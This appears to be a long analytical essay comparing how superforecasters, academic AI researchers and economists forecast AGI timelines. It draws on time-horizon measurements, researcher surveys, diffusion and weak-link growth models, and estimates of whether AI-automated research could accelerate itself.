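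The eight-hour forecasts imply that progress will slow after 2026. The superforecasters' medians put the 80% horizon at 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in the middle of 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 15 months. The experts' medians imply a doubling time of nearly three years. Individual experts may not hold both opinions, but as a group they forecast an abrupt slowdown starting in January 2027. The superforecasters forecast a milder slowdown and were more coherent on this question.

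Panellists had some reasons to expect a slowdown, at least in what METR would report. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so a panellist might have expected models to reach the milestone before anyone could confirm it. The difficulty of a tenfold increase in task length also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who had seen models improve quickly over the easier range could reasonably have expected the next tenfold increase to take longer.

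Still, both groups' dates look late. METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons, so the recent doubling time is a fair guide to either. The 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the recent rate, it will reach eight hours in early October 2026, or in late February 2027 at the old rate of every seven months.

A more cautious estimate starts from the November results, in which Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. In the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, eight times the best 80% horizon then measured. If that ratio still applies, 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about 3.4 hours at 80%, almost exactly what the panel expected for the end of the year. The 80% horizon would then reach eight hours in April 2027 if it doubles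 every 3.6 months, or in August 2027 if it doubles every seven. These dates are extrapolations and the trend could break, but they all fall before 2028. The superforecasters' median is likely to be off by about a year and the experts' by about three.

This reverses the ranking from 2022, when the experts were less wrong about AI. But this comparison again covers only one quantity, and the panel's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists. It gives no strong reason to rank superforecasters first, though it is evidence against the idea that they are always the slowest to anticipate AI progress.

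### Whether a long horizon means AGI is near

A forecaster can underestimate AI progress on a benchmark and still be right about AGI. METR's tasks, for example, are self-contained, mostly in software, and have clear criteria for success. Its human time estimates reflect how long a new hire or freelancer would need, rather than someone who already knows the project. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier work.

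Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that the gap between METR's tasks and employees' own work is enormous. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that Naam estimates the 80% horizon on tasks inside the companies at about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam infers those longer figures from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from running METR's tasks, so they may be too high. Naam also addresses the objection that employees may give models some tasks that nobody could complete. Even if the ratio were only ten, an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks would mean less than an hour on an employee's own work.

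METR's newer tests show the same pattern, though less dramatically. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff judged none good enough. The best, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

The superforecasters' caution made their forecasts of test scores less accurate, but it might hurt their AGI forecasts less. If useful work lags far behind benchmarks, someone who underestimates benchmark progress and also ignores the lag can arrive at a sensible date because the two errors cancel out. That would be more luck than judgement, and no reason to trust their next forecast.

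### When base rates help and when they mislead

Those who think forecasting skill transfers can point to habits that don't depend on the subject. Superforecasters look for comparable cases before considering what is special about the present one, revise often, and try to keep their answers consistent with each other. There is some evidence of revision in the panel, where superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 more than experts did, though they also started lower.

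Good forecasters also need to know when not to revise. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Fed had not signalled that it would stop, and that they were right.

Something similar may have happened with time horizons. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In March Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed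 much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 27 hours that METR measured in November is much closer to her first forecast than to her second. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because METR's new tasks are harder, and the year isn't over. She had also warned that the February estimate was noisy. But if the comparison is roughly fair, a specialist who works at METR did better by using a trend with a small adjustment, as a superforecaster would have recommended, than by reacting to a striking new result.

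That method worked because the trend it started from was already steep. The base rate in Cotra's January forecast was a rate of growth, a doubling roughly every seven months. A forecaster who had started from how rarely machines master a new skill would have been badly wrong, and so would one who kept using the seven-month doubling time for many years after it had fallen to 3.6 months. Base rates mislead when a trend accelerates because observations from before the acceleration bias the estimate towards the old, slower rate.

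A forecaster could have this weakness and still have an excellent record. If trends break on 10% of tournament questions and she always gives a break a 5% chance, her average Brier score is 0.0925. A perfectly calibrated rival who always says 10% scores 0.09, and it would take a very large number of questions to tell them apart. If half of all trends in AI break and she still says 5%, her score on AI questions is about 0.45, against 0.25 for someone who says 50%. Her overall ranking would hardly suffer, because few tournament questions were about AI.

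It is uncertain whether this describes real superforecasters. In 2022 they gave the AI results that later occurred an average chance of 9.7%, which fits the description fairly well. But their 2026 forecasts do not fit it, because they expected faster progress in time horizons than the experts did. They may have learned from the earlier miss.

Superforecasters' record shows real skill, and the 2022 tournament suggests that this skill helps about as much as an expert's knowledge on questions that resolve within three years. Nobody has a record on longer horizons. An outsider therefore has no good reason to think that superforecasters reason about AGI better or worse than specialists. On current evidence, superforecasters and the experts in these studies are cognitive peers on AGI, in the loose sense of "equal" that group comparisons require.

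### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its running test of forecasting accuracy. If that is right, people who aren't superforecasters can now draw on the same skill. An economist could ask a model to turn a set of facts into a calibrated probability, and a lab employee could do the same with unpublished data, which would give them both the evidence and the skill. But the models' skill, like the superforecasters', may not carry over to AGI timelines, because both have been tested on questions that resolve soon enough to score.

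Good Judgment rejects the claim. The human scores date from July 2024, so the institute had to use statistics to compare them with those of newer models. The superforecasters behind those scores worked largely alone and updated little. Good Judgment also thinks the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are too easy to answer from databases. Some questions come from prediction markets, where a model may just copy the price. The institute had itself found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

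The company prefers a test by the *Financial Times* that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Fed's interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they kept the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

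Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and a handful of rate decisions is a small sample. But its complaint about the old baseline is sound. Models have improved a great deal since July 2024, so it is quite plausible that they now match the forecasts people made then. We can't infer from this how well the same people would do today, working in teams and with AI to help them. The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

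The complaint about people working alone also applies to AGI forecasts. The panel's dates come from survey answers, and it repeated some questions only after nine months. If Good Judgment is right that discussion and frequent updating are essential to superforecasting, the superforecasters' median of 2047 reflects the views of skilled individuals, and a team that debated AGI every week might settle on a different year.

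## What academic researchers know, and how consistently they forecast

Academic AI researchers usually understand how models work far better than superforecasters do, but they see less of the newest models than lab staff. Their understanding of how models work could still be decisive if AGI depends on an idea that no company has yet turned into a product.

### What academics can and can't see

Universities pay people to work on theory and on methods that current products don't use. One example is continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning after its training ends. If AGI requires this, the people who study it may have a better idea than most lab staff of how far away AGI is.

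Academics are also free to publish failures and criticism that a company might prefer to keep quiet, and some collect data on a scale that rivals a company's. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI did over 6,000 text-based tasks. Lab staff can't learn from their benchmark scores whether an experienced worker would accept the AI's work.

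Academics lack frontier computing power, unreleased models and the labs' internal data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make up for some of this. Academics can retrain these models or examine their internal workings, which the owners of closed models rarely allow. The best open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by some months, but this matters less for forecasting than it seems, because academics can pay to use the commercial models to find out what AI can do.

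Suppose the best open-weight model is six months behind the best commercial model, which is four months behind what a lab uses internally. An academic who tests only open models is ten months behind the lab, and one who tests commercial models is four months behind. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the lab's model would have about seven times the horizon the first academic measures and about twice the horizon the second measures. Either academic can correct for the lag if they know its size, but they can't learn from open models or papers whether a training run now under way is going better than forecast, and that evidence matters most for the next few years.

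The lag may also grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

Kelly's first condition requires equal familiarity with the arguments as well as the data. Some academics are less familiar with the arguments, for reasons unrelated to access. Everyone Field and colleagues interviewed at a frontier company reported regular discussions at work about AI that improves AI. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. Another said that raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, where people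 take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance.

Some of this scepticism rests on evidence, since the field has a long history of unmet promises. But if doubt is also safer for academics' careers, that incentive can bias them towards late dates, much as owning shares can bias lab staff towards early ones. The interviews are weak evidence about academics in general, because only nine participants were academics, five of them PhD students, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

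Migration between the groups may explain part of their disagreement. Participants at labs told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join labs. In a hypothetical group of 100 academics, half expect AGI by 2035. If 40 of these believers and 10 of the doubters take jobs at labs, 80% of the lab group will expect AGI by 2035, but only 20% of the remaining academics will, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind. The academics' doubts would then reflect who left for the labs, not an assessment of the labs' evidence.

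### Three surveys and a gap of decades

The best-known forecasts by AI researchers come from a series of surveys of people who published at leading conferences, both academics and company employees. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, from 2016, which went to 1,634 researchers and had a response rate of 21%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%.

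In each survey, the organisers asked about two milestones. The first is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second is when machines could do the same for every occupation. The organisers told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what firms will adopt.

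| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task. But occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone. The respondents also gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics only by about 2050, three years after their date for every task, though a difference that small could be noise.

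According to AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, different participants answered the two questions, so few if any individuals contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. Most of the gap must therefore come from the questions themselves.

Grace and colleagues consider several explanations for why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap unless researchers are very pessimistic about disruption. The average respondent gave a 35% chance that machines could do every task within 20 years and a 12% chance for every occupation. For disruption alone to explain the difference, respondents would have to think that serious disruption to science was at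 least 65% likely in that time. More plausibly, people gave later dates for occupations because they had just considered surgeons, truck drivers and other particular jobs, or because, despite the instructions, they were thinking about when employers would adopt the machines.

If respondents misread the question, they are less inconsistent than the 69-year gap suggests. A second wording effect is harder to excuse, because the milestone stays the same. The organisers asked half the participants how many years it would take for the milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it was within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the median raw answers for 2023.

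| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a stated time |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

So even for tasks alone, asking the question the other way round doubled the predicted wait. Grace and colleagues, who fitted a curve to each person's answers before combining them, also found that it doubled, from 17 years to 34. Whatever the true date is, at least one of those two answers must be wrong by at least eight and a half years.

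Adamczewski combined the tasks and occupations questions into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that people quote the tasks result far more often than the occupations result, which makes researchers' timelines look shorter and more settled than they are. A quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

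### What the inconsistency counts against

Someone with a firm view of when AGI will arrive should give roughly the same answer however the question is phrased. When a change of wording moves the median by decades, many respondents are probably working out a date on the spot. This inconsistency is evidence of poor reasoning about dates, whatever the right date is, so an outsider can use it under Christensen's rule of independence.

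Inconsistent forecasts aren't evidence that academic researchers misunderstand AI. An architect who says that a restaurant will take one year to build, and then that its kitchen, cellar and dining room will take three, may still know how to build it, but neither date is reliable. Forecasting AGI means guessing how much money and computing power people will devote to the problem and how many obstacles remain, then turning those guesses into a probability. Researchers don't need to do any of this to explain why a training method fails. Grace and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing their respondents as experts in AI research but saying they know of no unusual forecasting skill among them.

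The inconsistency also doesn't show that academics reason less well than the other groups, because wording affects most people. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. A fair comparison would require asking superforecasters, lab staff and economists the same pairs of questions. For now, the surveys are only a reason not to give academics' dates extra weight for their technical knowledge.

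Low response rates add to the uncertainty, though Grace and colleagues consider 15% normal for a survey of this size. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such samples may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that people unconcerned about AI's risks had never opened the invitation. Either bias would probably make the published dates too early.

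Forecasts also depend on which researchers are surveyed. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 and found that those at a meeting devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty. Across all three, the median respondent expected AI to be capable of 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes another 25 years in the median forecasts, so a small change in the definition of AGI can move its predicted date by decades.

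### What has changed since 2023

The 2047 figure is now three years old, and it came from a survey whose estimate had shifted by 13 years over the preceding year. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with over 1,000 researchers, but the results were still unpublished in July 2025, when Katja Grace wrote that they "should be out soon" in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Survey results that take more than seven months to publish are a poor guide to current expert opinion when time horizons are doubling every few months.

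One of its forecasts already looks badly wrong. According to Todd, the median respondent in December 2024 thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Formally validating that result could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

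The researchers got this wrong in their own field, so technical knowledge evidently did not prevent a large error. But almost nobody else predicted it either. Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In his scoring of recent forecasts, AI experts underestimated the pace of progress but still did better than superforecasters.

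*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. A researcher could want this because AGI seems close or because today's models already worry them, so the survey is less informative about timing. The conditional median of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is a better source for a more recent view of dates.

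### The AAAI survey on scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a panel report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). It included a survey of 475 people, and according to TechSpot, 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Van der Weij notes that 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. At least 64% of the academics must therefore have held this view, even if every other respondent did.

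This result measures doubt about scaling, not when respondents expect AGI, though it is often quoted as support for long timelines. Suppose a respondent gives scaling a 15% chance of producing AGI by 2035 and thinks that, if it fails, there is a 50% chance that someone finds the missing method by then. Their probability of AGI by 2035 is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about 58%. They would count among the 76% and still have a median date before 2035.

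The panel's reasons for doubt are easier to check. According to The Decoder's summary, the panel thought AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, lacked the structured memory for events that people have, and were weak at causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world.

Later results have overtaken the first of these, at least in software. Participants interviewed by Field and colleagues in the summer of 2025 described AI as capable of tasks lasting one or two hours. By November 2026, METR had measured 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks. Todd adds that the four drivers of progress he identified in March 2025 (pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models more computation when they answer, and software that lets them act as agents) have all continued to work.

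The other objections have held up better, mainly because recent successes hardly test them. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a model can score well without remembering last week's work or learning from it. Solving an open problem in mathematics requires long chains of deduction, but it doesn't require running experiments to separate cause from coincidence, or handling objects. A human employee who forgot every previous assignment would struggle in most jobs, even if each day's work was excellent. If continual learning turns out to be necessary and hard, the doubters may be right about AGI even though they underestimated nearly all of the AI progress that came before it.

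### A case for late dates and a case for early ones

A PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed gave perhaps the best academic argument for long timelines, which is that AI could become superb at carrying out research and still depend on people to decide what to research. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, but even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. Often nobody can recognise a breakthrough until years later. Models tend to learn what is typical of their training data instead of what is exceptional, and developers can't easily reward good judgement when nobody knows how to grade it.

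The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports part of this. It points out that AI researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Participants in 11 of the interviews also mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and better ideas would still need to be tested.

The argument mostly holds despite the breakthroughs in mathematics, because mathematicians had already chosen the problems and a proof is unusually easy to check compared with a research programme. Anthropic's test of research judgement is stronger evidence against the argument, but it covered only what to do next in a work session, not which research directions to pursue.

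A larger weakness is that AGI may not need this ability. Few professionals ever have an idea that transforms their field. If AGI means matching good professionals across all occupations, AI could reach that level through steady improvement while people still supply the rare great ideas. The argument is stronger against a sudden acceleration led by AI researchers than against AGI by 2040.

The study by Mertens and colleagues is the most useful academic evidence for short timelines. They tested whether AI advances in "crashing waves" (abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks) or "rising tides" (gradual improvement across many tasks at once), and found little sign of waves. On text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, they expect success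 rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

A rough extrapolation produces such figures. Going from 60% to 70% raises the odds of success from 1.5 to about 2.3, a factor of 1.56 in five quarters. If the odds keep growing at that rate until the middle of 2030, they reach about 12.5 to 1, or 93%, without any breakthrough or acceleration. Gradual progress would also make academics' lack of access less of a handicap, because they could anticipate later advances from public results.

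But 93% success on separate tasks is well short of AGI. If a project needs 20 such tasks, any failure ruins it, and failures are independent, a model will finish the project only 23% of the time. The forecast is also for work of minimally sufficient quality, whereas the panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional. Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that language models could plausibly attempt, so their sample leaves out much of the work that would reveal missing abilities.

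## What economists' knowledge of diffusion and growth adds

Some of the AI researchers surveyed may have given late dates because they were thinking about when employers would adopt AI, which is a question for economists. The changes people usually expect from AGI, such as automated jobs and faster growth, take three steps: AI becomes able to do the work, firms adopt it, and output rises. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, warn that forecasters often merge the first step with the later ones. Separating the steps lets an outsider ask which one an economist's training helps with.

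### From a capable model to a reorganised firm

General-purpose technologies, which most industries can use, tend to spread slowly. When explaining why AI would raise growth only modestly, the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity figures.

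Part of the delay comes from complementary investment, meaning the other changes a firm has to make before it benefits from a new technology. A law firm that buys a model to draft contracts gains little until it has organised its old contracts for the model to use, decided who checks the drafts, and found other work for its junior lawyers.

This investment can lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their usual work for two years to reorganise it around AI. The firm sells 10% less while paying the same wages, so its measured productivity falls, even though it is building something valuable. If the reorganisation then raises output to 25% above the original level, a graph of productivity dips and then climbs like a J, so economists call this the productivity J-curve. Flat productivity figures are therefore weak evidence that AI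 can't do much, because firms may still be in the early part of the curve.

### Weak links

Even if every firm adopted AI, output would not rise in proportion to what AI can do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, called the weak link, however abundant the others become.

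Suppose σ = ½, all tasks matter equally, and total output starts at 1. If AI takes over a share s of the tasks and multiplies their output by m, the formula gives a new total output of 1 ÷ (s/m + 1 − s).

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Total output if AI does them 100 times over | Total output if AI does them a million times over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
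| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000,000 |

When half the tasks are automated, making AI ten thousand times more productive adds almost nothing to output. Output rises enormously only when AI takes over the last few tasks. The table doesn't account for workers moving from automated tasks to the remaining ones. This would raise output further, but the remaining tasks would still limit it.

As a real example, Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. In an economy full of capable AI, the weak link could be checking the AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification, rather than the cost of automation, will hold back growth.

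Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its history of automation relies on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". Errors in that measurement would affect the dates more than the direction of the result.

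### Which definitions of AGI depend on adoption

Whether any of this should affect an AGI timeline depends on the milestone.

| Milestone | Does adoption matter? | Do weak links in the economy matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A system on sale that outperforms professionals at no more than five times their cost (the expert panel's definition) | Hardly | No |
| Machines could do every occupation (the AI researchers' survey) | No | No |
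| AI does half of all office work | Yes | Only if they make adoption less profitable |
| The economy grows by 10% a year | Yes | Yes |

The first milestone requires a company to offer the system at the right price, but doesn't require anyone to buy it. So an economist who expects firms to take 20 years to reorganise has no reason to give a later date than a computer scientist who expects them to take two.

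Those two could agree completely about AI and still disagree about the date of the third milestone. Suppose both expect a system that can do nearly all office work to go on sale in 2030 and to be doing about 6% of that work by the end of the year. The odds that AI does any given hour of office work are then about 1 to 16, and four doublings would make them even. The computer scientist thinks the odds will double every year, so AI will do half of all office work by the end of 2034. The economist thinks they will double every three and a half years, so AI won't reach half until the end of 2044. If a journalist reported these forecasts as "AGI by 2034" and "AGI by 2044", readers would think the two disagreed about the technology.

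Adoption somewhat affects capability, because sales help pay for the next model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that even minor obstacles to deployment would slow revenue growth and therefore purchases of computing power. They add that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This changes a forecast of AGI in 2028 only slightly, since labs have already raised much of the money, but it could matter a great deal for a forecast of 2040.

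### How research output depends on people, chips and ideas

Economists have also studied something that bears directly on the first step, namely how quickly research produces new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues apply a standard growth model to AI:

improvement in algorithms = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research labour, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model to the same standard. λ measures how much extra researchers help. If β is above zero, each percentage gain in A takes more work than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

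AI seems to be no exception. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have labs' research staff and chips. The model implies that if staff and chips only doubled each year, efficiency would eventually only double too. No lab can keep tripling its staff for long, since one that started with 5,000 employees would have almost 300 million after ten years. Unless AI takes over much of the research, or more chips compensate for slower hiring, progress in algorithms should slow in the 2030s, and a forecaster who extends the recent trend will give dates that are too early.

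If AI does take over algorithmic research, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they use to measure capability. If each point raised research effort by 15%, those 0.065 points would raise it by about 1%, which would eventually yield another 1% gain in efficiency. If each point raised research effort by more than 15%, each round of improvement would be bigger than the last.

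Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which comes to about 9% per point. That estimate is probably too high, because staff seem to have overestimated the gain and because labour is only one input to research. But the return has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

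A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. At 9% a point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of a little under 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of somewhat more than 2%. The speed-up that METR later measured at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that roughly doubles the pace of research and then stops adding to it. A 1.7-fold acceleration of AI research is a good reason to move near-term forecasts earlier, but it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating without limit.

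### Whether AI labour can replace scarce computing power

Researchers also need chips for experiments, and a lab can't produce those by running more copies of a model. If AI multiplies research labour by ten while computing power for experiments stays the same, the effect on research progress depends on how much each input contributes and how well labour can replace computing power.

| Assumption | Research effort rises to |
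|---|---|
| Labour counts for 70%, σ = 1 | 5.0 times |
| Labour and computing power count equally, σ = 1 | 3.2 times |
| They count equally, σ = ½ | 1.8 times |
| Neither can replace the other at all, σ = 0 | No change |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the 70% figure, which is labour's share of US research spending overall. AI labs probably spend a smaller share on people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models, and using that share with σ = 1 would lower the first row to 2.2. The second row uses the same assumption as Cotra's estimate of the extra research labour behind Anthropic's speed-up.

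Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it with two models, using the limited data available. Computing power and labour replace each other easily in the first model, but σ is close to zero in the second, which allows for experiments that must grow along with the largest models. So the data are consistent with either possibility: AI researchers could greatly speed up progress on existing chips, or they would mostly have to wait for more chips.

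The lab evidence may help to settle this. With equal weights and σ = ½, no amount of extra labour can more than double research effort. If Cotra is right that algorithms at Anthropic are improving two to three times as fast as before, and AI labour is the main cause, σ is probably above ½ at today's scale. Extra chips for experiments, or AI that wastes fewer chips, could also explain the speedup, and only people inside the company can check.

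Human work can be a weak link in research too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways for AI to improve: getting more research out of each chip, and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. If AI does 90% of research tasks a hundred times over, the weak-link formula gives a total output of 9.2. Doubling AI's efficiency raises this only to 9.6, while halving the human share, from 10% to 5%, raises it to 16.8. For forecasting, a test of whether models can choose research directions is therefore more useful than another test of how quickly they write code. The paper leaves out shortages of computing power, so it doesn't show whether those would stop progress anyway.

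Even a loop that takes off might not lead straight to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks with easily checked answers, such as software and mathematics. The acceleration may also run out. For example, if code already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance, AI can at most double its speed.

Economists have a clear account of which quantities matter for AGI timelines, but labs have the data on them. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend running AI for research, although they cite a report by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Their group partly combines the two perspectives, since the lead author works at METR and most of the others are at universities.

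### What economists themselves forecast

The best survey of economists on AI and growth is by Karger and colleagues, who ran it from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, similar to the expert panel's. They told respondents to ignore adoption when choosing between the scenarios, and asked for economic forecasts under each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

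| Group | Average chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Annual growth around 2050, all things considered | Annual growth around 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | Not compared here | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Economists and AI experts give similar estimates of how likely rapid AI progress is. The middle half of economists put the chance between 7% and 20%, and the middle half of AI experts put it between 5% and 20%. The two groups differ more about how rapid progress would affect growth. If it happens, the AI experts expect growth around 2050 to be almost two percentage points higher than the economists do.

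The sample has weaknesses, since most of the invited economists did not take part and those who did were younger and less cited. When Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region, the results changed little. A separate sample from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts. In a 2025 poll of leading economists by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much, according to Karger and colleagues.

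Karger and colleagues also tested the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Their results suggest otherwise. Economists' disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16.1% of the total variance in growth forecasts for 2030, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about which scenario was likely. Nearly all the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty.

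The 0.3% is low partly because economists believe capability has little effect on growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it 45%, while both expect growth of 3.3% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Their growth forecasts would differ by less than 0.4 points. The low figure therefore doesn't show that economists agree about capability, which is the disagreement that matters for an AGI timeline. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

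### Furman and McCrory at Harvard

In September 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard professor who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, discussed why such capable AI has had so little visible effect. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026) contains a transcript in Chinese.

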